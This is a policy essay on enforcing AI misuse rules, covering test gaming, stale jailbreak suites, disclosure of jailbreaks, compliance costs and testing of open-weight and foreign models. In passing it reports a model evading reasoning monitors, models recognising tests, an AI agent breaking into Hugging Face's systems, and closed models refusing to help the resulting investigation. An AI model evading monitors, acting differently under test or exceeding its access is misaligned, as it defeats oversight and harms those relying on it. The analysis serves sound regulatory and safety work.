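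Repeated checks can also reveal unintended failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, notes Anthropic's disclosure that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A review of documents would have missed the gap for as long as the company did, but regular attacks on the live product might have found it.

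Outside auditors are most useful against selective summaries, provided they can see the evidence and publish their own conclusions. METR could do both to a large extent, since Anthropic gave it non-public data and interviews with researchers and METR kept control of its conclusions. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by Brinsa. A regulator with access to the unredacted report could assess that evidence directly.

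Developers' voluntary commitments fall well short of this. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 developers had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The regular outside reviews in Anthropic's framework at the time covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that Tern held every required meeting even if its chatbot failed most of its tests.

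Whistleblowers can expose deliberate cheating because somebody has to build it. An engineer who wrote code to recognise the regulator's accounts would know its purpose. California's whistleblower protection might not cover that engineer, because it is limited to staff who handle critical safety risks. Wider protection would cost little and make deliberate cheating riskier for developers. It would not help with a model that recognises tests by itself, because there may be no employee who knows about it.

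Penalties for false statements work best alongside these checks. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation, whereas Volkswagen's criminal fine in the United States alone was $2.8 billion. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns about $42 million a month. If a false statement let it avoid a month's delay to a product that brings in a tenth of its revenue, it would gain about $4 million, so the penalty might not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine is more likely to deter it because that fine rises with a company's turnover. Neither fine applies to vague promises, so the threat of a fine gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague.

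### How easily outsiders can detect each kind of gaming

The ratings in this table are judgements from the cases above, and assume that the regulator has the access described in the third column.

| Kind of gaming | What would reveal it | What the regulator needs | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing too much | Harmless requests go unanswered | An ordinary account | Easy |
| Training on the known suite | Results worsen on unseen attacks more than rivals' do | A secret suite | Fairly easy |
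| Special version for testers | Customers' version does worse | Ordinary accounts and version records | Fairly easy for hosted models; easy for open-weight ones, whose files anyone can compare |
| Model recognises the test | Results worsen when testers disguise the prompts | Realistic tests, and perhaps access to the model's internal signals | Hard |
| Vague framework | The text contains no measurable limits | The published framework | Easy to see, but often legal |
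| Selective summary | The full evidence supports a different impression | Unredacted reports and interviews | Hard from outside |
| Claiming that the rule does not apply | Internal use or records contradict the claim | Power to investigate | Hard where the scope depends on judgement |
| Hollow safety case | Unresolved hazards or missing evidence | A reviewer with time and expertise | Moderate, if someone reads it closely |

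Outsiders can detect most test gaming by using the chatbot, because the cheating has to change how it behaves. Evidence that a developer has gamed procedural rules is mostly inside the company, where a regulator needs legal powers or an insider's help to find it. This makes outcome-based rules easier to enforce, but only if officials keep testing after release. Volkswagen's cars passed their official tests for years before anyone published measurements from the road. As models get better at recognising tests, the enforcement advantage could shrink, and regulators would have to rely more on developers' internal records of how their models behave in real use.

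## How attack suites and required procedures go out of date

Suppose Tern's chatbot passes the regulator's test in January without cheating. The score shows how well the chatbot resisted one set of attacks on one date. The regulator will rely on that score for months, while attackers try methods that weren't in the suite. The score is useful over that period only if resistance to the tested attacks helps predict resistance to new ones.

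### What a pass says about untested attacks

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that test scores are a poor guide to whether a model is safe. They contrast safety tests for AI with crash tests for cars. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed, because engineers understand how speed and the car's construction affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so a tester who sees a model refuse one request can't work out which others it will refuse. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators who approve models based on test scores will certify unsafe ones.

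To show how unstable benchmark scores are, researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a public benchmark, wrote 20 versions of each that changed the format but kept the meaning, and sent them all to 11 models. For most models, the scores from the best and worst versions were at least 5 percentage points apart, and for one model the gap reached 20 points. Some gap among 20 scores is likely by chance, but for a typical model, 11 of the 45 pairs of versions they compared differed significantly, when chance alone would produce two or three.

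A gap of 5 points could decide whether Tern passes. If attacks succeed 3% of the time with one format and 8% with another, Tern would pass a 5% limit with the first format and fail with the second. A regulator can reduce this problem by testing many versions of each request and using the average or worst result. The models in the experiment were also small by current standards, and larger ones may vary less between formats. The theoretical objection still applies despite both points, because a tester can only include versions that somebody thought of.

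Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate uses instead. In high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, a person would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine the system's behaviour after release. In lower-risk uses, such as summarising documents, the provider would have to give users clear warnings. Such a rule should go out of date slowly, because officials would classify uses without having to follow how models work.

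Classifying AI systems by use suits accidents better than misuse. A doctor can check an AI system's diagnosis before acting on it, but someone who wants a poison has no reason to let a supervisor read the chatbot's answer. A general-purpose chatbot also has no single use to classify. If officials put Tern's chatbot in the lower tier, an attacker would see a warning and continue.

Enforcing a minimum standard, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, doesn't require the prediction that Stanovsky and colleagues reject, because the tester has already broken any model that fails. *Beyond Benchmarks* is therefore a strong argument against certifying a chatbot as safe, but it gives little reason not to bar a chatbot that known attacks defeat. The standard does have to be updated to include the attacks people actually use.

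### Why a fixed suite gets easier to pass

Developers block attacks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well. They mostly built new versions of the underlying methods instead. A suite of copied prompts would partly measure how thoroughly each developer had searched the internet for them, and it would get easier to pass every month even if no developer deliberately tuned its model to the test.

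The following example uses invented figures. In January, 60 of the 500 attacks in an official suite (12%) succeed against Tern's chatbot. They exploit six underlying weaknesses, with ten attacks for each. By December, Tern's engineers have stopped 50 of the 60. They could have done this by teaching the filters to recognise those 50 prompts or by repairing five of the six weaknesses. In December, the regulator has a team write 500 new attacks using the same methods.

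| Invented results | January | December, if Tern blocked 50 prompts | December, if Tern repaired five weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official suite | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Newly written attacks | 12% | 12% | 2% |

The official suite gives the same result in both cases. Only the new attacks show whether the chatbot has become harder to misuse.

Something similar happened with GPT-5.6, although the real figures are less tidy. In the model's system card, a report on safety tests, OpenAI describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after further work on the safeguards. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the Institute reported, but the Institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The Institute's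 testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the filters, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the same pattern for the next generation. Cyber jailbreaks that testers had reported earlier no longer produced working exploits, but new searches found others, which OpenAI then addressed. In a sign of progress, four outside companies looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

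A fixed suite can also exaggerate progress if its attacks were chosen because they worked on earlier models. OpenAI's static test consists of prompts that automated attack programs wrote to defeat its earlier models. Those models do badly on it, so a new model would look better even if it had different weaknesses. In a separate post, OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those requests in the same way, part of the improvement comes from how it chose them.

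### Attacks that change with the model

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to what the model does. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that defences which stopped nearly all static attacks still failed against adaptive ones.

Suites still rely on static attacks because they take fewer resources to run than adaptive attacks, which require a new search against each live model. Timm and colleagues judged that search practical for a handful of prompts but not for a full comparison.

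An adaptive test should go out of date more slowly, because the attacking program adjusts to each new model by itself. Different developers would then face different prompts, so the regulator would have to test every model with the same attacker and the same budget. OpenAI's adaptive test works roughly this way. It measures how often a model withstands all of a given number of attempts, and how that share changes as the number of attempts rises.

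### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes how the institute's testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed ten minutes for the first system, where a publicly known weakness still worked, and seven hours for the second, where they had to invent a new attack.

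The first system would have failed a suite of known attacks and the second might well have passed, though the experts broke both. The comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects, so it doesn't establish a general rate of improvement. Davies reported the same change in a talk, and also gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

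A regulator could base the pass mark on how many hours experts need to break a chatbot, instead of the percentage of attacks that succeed. The hours can keep rising after the success rate on a fixed suite has fallen to zero. But as experts and their tools improve, they will break the same chatbot sooner, so a seven-hour minimum would tend to become stricter over time, while a fixed list of attacks becomes easier to pass.

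When an open-weight model passes an attack test, that result can only become less reliable as people find new attacks. Tern can update a hosted chatbot when someone finds a new jailbreak, and the regulator can test it again. The Institute points out that if Tern has released the model's files, it can no longer patch them, and users can switch off any outside monitoring. A regulator deciding whether to allow such a release would have to consider the attacks people might develop for as long as copies exist.

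### A required procedure that made security worse

Procedures go out of date too, as password rules did. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote guidance that told people to change their passwords regularly and include unusual characters. Federal agencies, universities and large companies adopted it. Burr later said in a *Wall Street Journal* interview that the advice was largely incorrect, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *The man who wrote those password rules has a new tip* (2017).

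People who are forced to change their passwords regularly tend to choose weaker ones and alter them only slightly at each change. *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, in its answers to common questions, warns that this creates a "false sense of security", because an attacker who has an old password can try the usual alterations. A company could therefore pass an audit of its password rules even though those rules made its passwords easier to guess.

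NIST took 14 years to reverse its advice to change passwords periodically. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Newton and colleagues, 2017), which Burr co-authored, told organisations that they should not require periodic changes without evidence that someone had stolen a password. The next revision took eight more years. NIST released a first draft, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, in December 2022 and a second in August 2024. The final version, *Authentication and Authenticator Management* (2025), changed "should not" to "shall not".

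In a public comment on the second draft, *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) asked NIST for plainer wording because many security professionals still believed that the agency recommended making passwords expire. An outdated procedure can remain in contracts, audit forms and habits long after the official text has changed.

Required AI procedures could also go out of date, and much faster. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues recommended that developers monitor a model's written reasoning, and a regulator might reasonably have required it. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers instructed it to. Those tests concerned sabotage by the model itself, not misuse by customers, and monitoring may still be well worth doing.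 But a rule that treated monitoring as sufficient would have needed a review within two months.

Required tests can also become pointless. By September OpenAI had retired two tests of whether hidden instructions in outside material could hijack a model, and two tests of hacking ability, because recent models did so well on them. If a law had named those tests, Tern would still have to run them and file the results, though officials would learn almost nothing from them about a new model.

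Management-based rules are less likely to go out of date because the developer can change its plan without waiting for a legislature. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. The EU's AI Act requires evaluation by "state-of-the-art" methods, so legislators don't have to amend that wording when the methods improve. This flexibility also lets a developer review an old plan, leave it unchanged and still comply.

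### How often rules and tests change

Existing rules and tests change at very different speeds.

| Way to stay current | A real example | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the statute | EU AI Act, published in 2024 and amended in 2026 | Two years |
| Leave it to a standards body | NIST's password guidance of 2003, 2017 and 2025 | 14 years, then eight |
| Revise the test on a schedule | Euro NCAP's crash ratings for cars sold in Europe | Three years |
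| Keep updating the question bank | China's standard for generative AI | At least monthly |
| Add attacks as researchers report them | Coordinated disclosure in cybersecurity | Continuous, with a delay of a few months before publication |

Statutes are a poor place for anything that depends on current technology. Under SB 53, a state department is to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them. Thresholds for which models a law covers are a particular problem because, as the UK AI Security Institute notes, the cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly. A law that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations may come to miss models as dangerous as the ones it was written for. A safer statute would set the duty to resist misuse, name the agency that sets the pass mark and specify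 how the agency may change it.

Standards bodies bring in more expertise but move slowly, partly because they consult widely. About two and a half years passed between NIST's first draft and its final text, longer than it took for the UK testers' time to rise from ten minutes to seven hours.

Car crash ratings offer a middle course. Euro NCAP, which gives new cars star ratings, now revises its tests every three years, so manufacturers can plan for the changes. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mainly because the tests had become more demanding. A buyer who compared the stars without the dates would think the car had become far more dangerous. Three years is probably too long between revisions of jailbreak tests, but dated ratings and announced revisions would work well there too.

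China's standard sensibly fixes the pass marks but not the questions. Monthly updates keep the test current only if the new questions are at least as hard as the old ones, and a provider that tests itself has little reason to make them that hard. An agency that wrote the questions would avoid this conflict of interest, but it would need staff who could find new jailbreaks as fast as attackers do, or it would have to get new jailbreaks from outside.

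### Feeding new jailbreaks into the suite

Independent researchers regularly find new jailbreaks that could keep attack suites current, but they often have nowhere to send them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. To report one involving chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, a researcher had to be accepted to a company's bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

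The confidentiality agreements can keep an attack out of a regulator's suite. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even ones it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. If someone found a jailbreak that worked on both Tern's chatbot and a rival's, Tern might be the only company that learned of it, and the rival's chatbot would keep passing the official test.

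Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can be more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the date with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic started the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its release over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does.

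They propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade their severity, warn every affected developer and the government at once, and allow publication after developers have had time to fix the problem. They base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though it depends on developers choosing to take part.

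A regulator that received such reports could write several new versions of each attack and add them to the suite, which would then test for the underlying weakness as well as the reported prompt. Researchers look hardest at models and subjects that interest them or pay well, so the suite could contain more attacks designed for the model of a developer with a generous bounty programme. To correct for this, the regulator would have to try each new attack on every developer's model and balance the selection. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would like to steal.

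### Notice and comparable scores

Developers can reasonably ask to know a rule before officials judge them by it, but their models change so fast that a long notice period could cover several generations. FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. By its second round of testing two weeks later, three of the four had released newer ones. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the regulator gave six months' notice of every new attack, Tern might already have withdrawn the chatbot by the time of the test.

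The regulator can announce most of the rule in advance without revealing the attacks. Tern needs to know which subjects the test covers, what counts as dangerous help, how much effort the attackers may use and what score it must reach. Six months' notice of changes to these would be fair, and would not help Tern prepare for particular prompts. Barring a product from sale calls for more notice than lowering its star rating, since a car with no stars can still be sold.

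Comparing scores over time is harder. OpenAI, like MLCommons, warns against comparing its new results with those it published earlier. OpenAI reruns some of its older models on the current tests, and a regulator could do the same with a reference model. Suppose Tern's attack success rate is 4% on the 2027 suite and 6% on the 2028 suite, while the reference model's rises from 10% to 15%. Both rates rose by half, so the most likely explanation is that the new suite is harder and Tern's safeguards are about as good as before. An open-weight model would be the best reference because its files stay the same, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model.

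A regulator can respond to urgent weaknesses between revisions of the attack suite and still give every developer the same test. Suppose a researcher reports a serious jailbreak in March. A process-based rule could give Tern 30 days to fix it, and the regulator could check the repair with a few new versions of the attack. The attack would then enter the scored suite for all developers at the next scheduled revision, in July.

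## What testing and documentation cost, and which developers bear it

Repeated tests and regular revisions of a risk plan cost money. Tern could have to pay separately to run the attack suite, to fix the weaknesses it reveals, and to prove to officials that the company has followed the rules. FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates a different cost, the amount an attacker would spend to break a model. A government wants to make that amount as high as possible without costing developers more than necessary.

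### The cost of running a test

The best published cost figures are for model queries. FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on its random attacks against Grok 4.5 and, by the same calculation, about $5,000 on those against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues screened the attacks because running them all on every request would have been "prohibitively expensive". But at the price they paid per attempt, a full run on Grok 4.5 would have cost at most about $50,000. That is a lot for a nonprofit that wants to test every new model, but not for a national regulator.

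The cost of testing depends heavily on the model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking was rising even as the price of using AI fell, because newer models are larger and produce much longer reasoning.

Paying people may cost more than running queries. Two outside experts rated each of FAR.AI's 180 technical requests. Five members of its red team labelled 600 responses, labelled 120 of them a second time, and rechecked the 84 on which the judge and the first labels disagreed. Timm and colleagues give no price for this work, so the table uses invented figures of 15 minutes per expert rating at $200 an hour and 10 minutes per label at $100 an hour.

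| Part of the test | What FAR.AI used | Cost | When the tester pays again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model queries | At least 40,000 attempts per model for the random attacks | About $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | After every update to the model |
| Specialist attackers | One red-teamer, 500 attacks | Not published | When the attacks go out of date |
| Domain experts | 360 ratings | About $18,000 at the invented rates | When the requests change |
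| Human labelling | 804 labels across four models | About $13,000 at the invented rates | After every update, to check the judge on new responses |

Suppose Tern updates its chatbot six times a year, and each retest needs $5,000 of queries and 200 new labels. At the same rates, the retests would cost about $50,000 a year. A regulator that tested every developer could spread the cost of the requests and attacks across all of them.

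More demanding tests cost more. One run of *AgenticRed* (2026), an automated search for better attack methods, takes about five days and $500 to $1,000 of computing. That price is for attacks on small open-weight models, so a search against a leading hosted model could cost much more. Disguising tests as ordinary use is also expensive. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports spending about $160,000 on model calls for one group of experiments. Checking whether the tests looked realistic cost roughly as much as producing them. A regulator should pay less, because it would need only one of the methods the researchers compared.

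Failed attacks can take up most of the budget. In *AIRTBench* (2025), which measured how well language models could attack AI systems, GPT-4o's attempts cost $2,657, and all but about $23 of that went on failed attempts. A chatbot that resists attacks well can therefore cost more to test than a weak one. Officials have to run the whole suite on it, but they can stop testing a weak one once it has failed too often to pass.

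### The cost of fixing what the test finds

A $50,000 test can reveal a weakness that costs millions to repair. One possible repair is to remove dangerous material from the training data. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI could test such changes on a near-copy of a small Nvidia model for about $100,000 per training run, or on a larger one for about $2 million. Retraining a leading model from scratch would cost far more, which helps explain why developers have been reluctant to experiment at that stage.

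Filters and monitors are cheaper to add, but Tern has to run them on every conversation. If Tern spends $10 million a year on computing and its monitors add 5%, they cost $500,000 a year, ten times as much as the retests in the earlier example. Tern would also lose some customers because its system refused harmless requests.

An outcome-based rule makes a developer pay for repairs if its model fails testing. A rule that only requires the developer to test the model and file the result can look cheaper because the developer may leave the weakness in place. The public then bears the harm if someone exploits it.

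### Official estimates of the cost of compliance

The best-known estimates concern the EU's AI Act and date from 2021, when it was still a proposal.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, plus 2–5% for verification | 5–15% of AI applications are high-risk |
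| CEPS and two consultancies, for the Commission | 17% of investment in an AI system; €193,000 to €330,000 for a new quality management system, plus €71,400 a year | 10% of systems are high-risk; the 17% applies in full only to a company that meets none of the requirements already |
| Center for Data Innovation | More than €30 billion by 2025; up to €400,000 for a small business | The 17% applies to all spending on AI; the business needs a new quality management system |

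The European Commission's figures come from its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021). *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, objected that the Center for Data Innovation had wrongly applied CEPS's 17% figure to every AI system. CEPS is right, because the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems.

The dispute over costs to small businesses is harder to settle. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *European AI Act* reports that a Commission official put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an AI system costing about €170,000, or roughly 4% of the price. That is far below the cost of a new quality management system, the procedures and records a company uses to control how it makes its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left this cost out because they thought most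 companies making AI already had such a system. That is probably true of a medical device maker but not of a five-person start-up with a hiring tool, so an estimate that includes this cost is more realistic for the start-up's first product.

The total cost also depends on how many systems count as high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned the 10% assumption because the Act defined the category so broadly, and asked for a new assessment.

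A later figure suggests that the Commission's original estimate, €100 million to €500 million for the whole law by 2025, was too low. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending simpler rules, including lighter technical documentation, to somewhat larger companies, and expected this to save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The two figures cover different periods and may count different costs, but one simplification could hardly save that much every year if the original estimate were right. The Commission also warned in its proposal that delays in producing technical standards and guidance could significantly raise costs.

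None of these estimates tells Tern what it would pay to test a general-purpose chatbot under Article 55, because they cover high-risk systems.

There seems to be no official public estimate of what the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois will cost developers. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites the nearest state figures, which concern other legislation. California estimated that initial compliance with its consumer privacy law would cost about $55 billion, but that law covers businesses across the economy, whereas the heaviest duties in SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, fall on a handful of developers. The other estimate, $7.5 million to $15 million a year, was for a proposed board on children's use of AI. The state would have paid that, not the developers, and the legislature dropped the board from the bill before the governor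 vetoed it.

### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argue that AI will soon do much of the work of complying with AI rules, including running tests, monitoring for incidents, filing reports and training employees. Governments could then worry less about regulating too early, and small companies would have less reason to fear the cost.

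One proposal is to write laws that take effect only once compliance is cheap. In one example, a law would penalise the unauthorised export of a model that could help an amateur to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect only after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models and miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones.

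The argument is strongest for paperwork, since an AI agent could follow changes in the law, complete New York's disclosure statement and turn the same test records into a separate report for each regulator. But if Tern can generate a 200-page risk plan in an hour, officials can no longer treat the plan's length and polish as evidence that anyone at Tern thought about the risks. They would also have more documents to read. O'Keefe and Frazier propose that regulators use AI too, which would help with the reading, but somebody would still have to check the plan against the chatbot.

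Attack testing is harder to automate than paperwork. Software already sends the prompts and judges most of the responses, and AI could do more of the labelling. But O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some red-teaming requires people. The attacks that FAR.AI's expert chose were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. AI may close that gap, but OpenAI already searches for jailbreaks automatically, and the UK AI Security Institute's testers still found others in GPT-5.6.

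Attackers can also use whatever makes testing cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of finding a jailbreak by 90%, regulators and attackers can both run ten times as many attacks for the same money. The regulator may then have to spend all its savings on a harder test to give the same assurance as before. Disclosure forms don't have to keep up with attackers, so falling prices should reduce the cost of paperwork more than the cost of attack testing.

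The proposed limit on errors would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find no mistakes. There are probably far too few such models. The Commerce Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but then the 1% limit would mean little.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that their law might take effect too late if dangerous abilities arrive before cheap compliance tools. They also warn that someone could use an automated test for pathogen engineering to train a model to do it better. If a law makes Tern wait six months before releasing a model's files, AI can make the paperwork cheaper, but it can't shorten the wait or reduce what the delay costs Tern.

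### Small developers

Fixed costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. By CEPS's figures, a new quality management system would cost 10% to 17% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of €2 million, but less than 0.1% for one with revenue of €500 million.

The European Commission still chose not to exempt small companies from the rules for high-risk AI, because a small software company can affect millions of people. It offered them help, such as supervised trials of new products. Its 2025 proposal would extend simplified quality management from the smallest companies to small and medium-sized ones, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. It would also extend other simplifications to companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in revenue, according to Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

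American states rely more on size thresholds. O'Keefe and Frazier explain that computing power can stand in for wealth because training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in 2023. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will reach that threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would therefore have applied only to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs.

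A revenue threshold can miss a developer that is both capable and rich. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese company's model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was only $105 million, well below the $500 million at which California's and New York's heaviest duties begin. But investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it could easily pay for a thorough attack test.

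It would be better to reduce small developers' paperwork than to exempt them from testing, because attackers look for weak models regardless of how much the developers earn. A public laboratory could run the tests at its own expense, so a small developer would pay only for fixing any problems found. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August 2026, estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, enough capacity for regular evaluations. That is small compared with the cost of training the models CAISI would test.

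### Open-weight and hosted models

A developer might struggle to meet a pass mark because it is small or because it releases its model's files. A hosted chatbot can pass partly because its provider screens messages and bans suspicious users. An open-weight model has only the safeguards its developer built into it, and users can often remove its refusal training. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found this easy to do with DeepSeek-R1 and with versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku that customers could fine-tune. Hosting therefore protects a model only if the provider also controls access to fine-tuning.

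FAR.AI left open-weight models off its first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, but it has promised to add a section. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

The case for a single standard is that the harm is the same whichever model an attacker uses. Just Security calls for one test for every model, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". A more lenient pass mark for open-weight models would lead attackers to use those models.

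Supporters of a separate standard reply that a pass mark designed around hosted models could amount to a ban on open weights. Such a ban would do harm, because people can run an open-weight model without sending their data to anyone, and researchers can inspect it. Open-weight models can also help defenders. According to Gleave, after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model to investigate because closed models refused to help.

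Hartford adds in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that a business can put its own filters around an open-weight model. This is good advice for businesses, but someone who downloads the model to make a weapon won't install filters.

A regulator can set the same limit on dangerous help for hosted and open-weight models but test them differently. It would test a hosted chatbot as customers get it, with its filters on, and an open-weight model after skilled testers had tried to remove its refusal training, since an attacker can do the same. The open-weight model could still pass if it had never learned the dangerous information. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss to keep such information out, and Gleave is optimistic about the method. Filtering will probably work less well for hacking, because writing malicious software takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

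This is a stricter test for open-weight models, and some developers would have to offer their most capable models only as hosted services. The strictness is justified for the most severe harms because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. For lesser harms, the benefits of open weights could reasonably outweigh the risk.

### When a government tests foreign rivals

The choice of test matters even more when a government compares its own country's models with a rival's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%. Agents built on that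 DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Critics saw this as industrial policy. Hartford objected that outsiders could not reproduce CAISI's private tests and that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. Hartford makes models with their refusals removed and so has a stake in the argument, but both points are reasonable. CAISI did compare DeepSeek with another open model, gpt-oss, so the claim that it had not is wrong.

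Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded files instead of using the company's own service, so any filters on that service played no part. In its 2026 report on Z.ai, CAISI describes a similar arrangement, with American models tested through their providers' services and safeguards switched on. It warns that Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. CAISI's method is a fair way to measure what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, but a poor way to judge which company builds better safeguards, because it mixes the effect of the developer's work with the effect of releasing the files.

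Even so, DeepSeek's weakness was probably real. In a test by Cisco, an American technology company, DeepSeek blocked none of the harmful prompts, while GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests about hacking, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused when testers had it build working attacks on software step by step.

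A foreign developer could lose its market after a bad test result. Just Security proposes using test results to decide which Chinese models American companies may host, and expects that none would come close to passing. The proposed standard would also measure whether a model repeats the views of the Chinese Communist Party. That would make the test easier to dismiss as political, because it would mix safety with ideology, as China's own standard does with "socialist core values". The pass mark will be more credible if the test measures only resistance to misuse.

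Just Security usefully suggests answering charges of protectionism by testing models jointly with allies, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. But allies may share America's interests, so a foreign developer would have more reason to accept the findings if the testers also evaluated its hosted service, reported results for American open-weight models separately, and let an independent auditor rerun the private tests.
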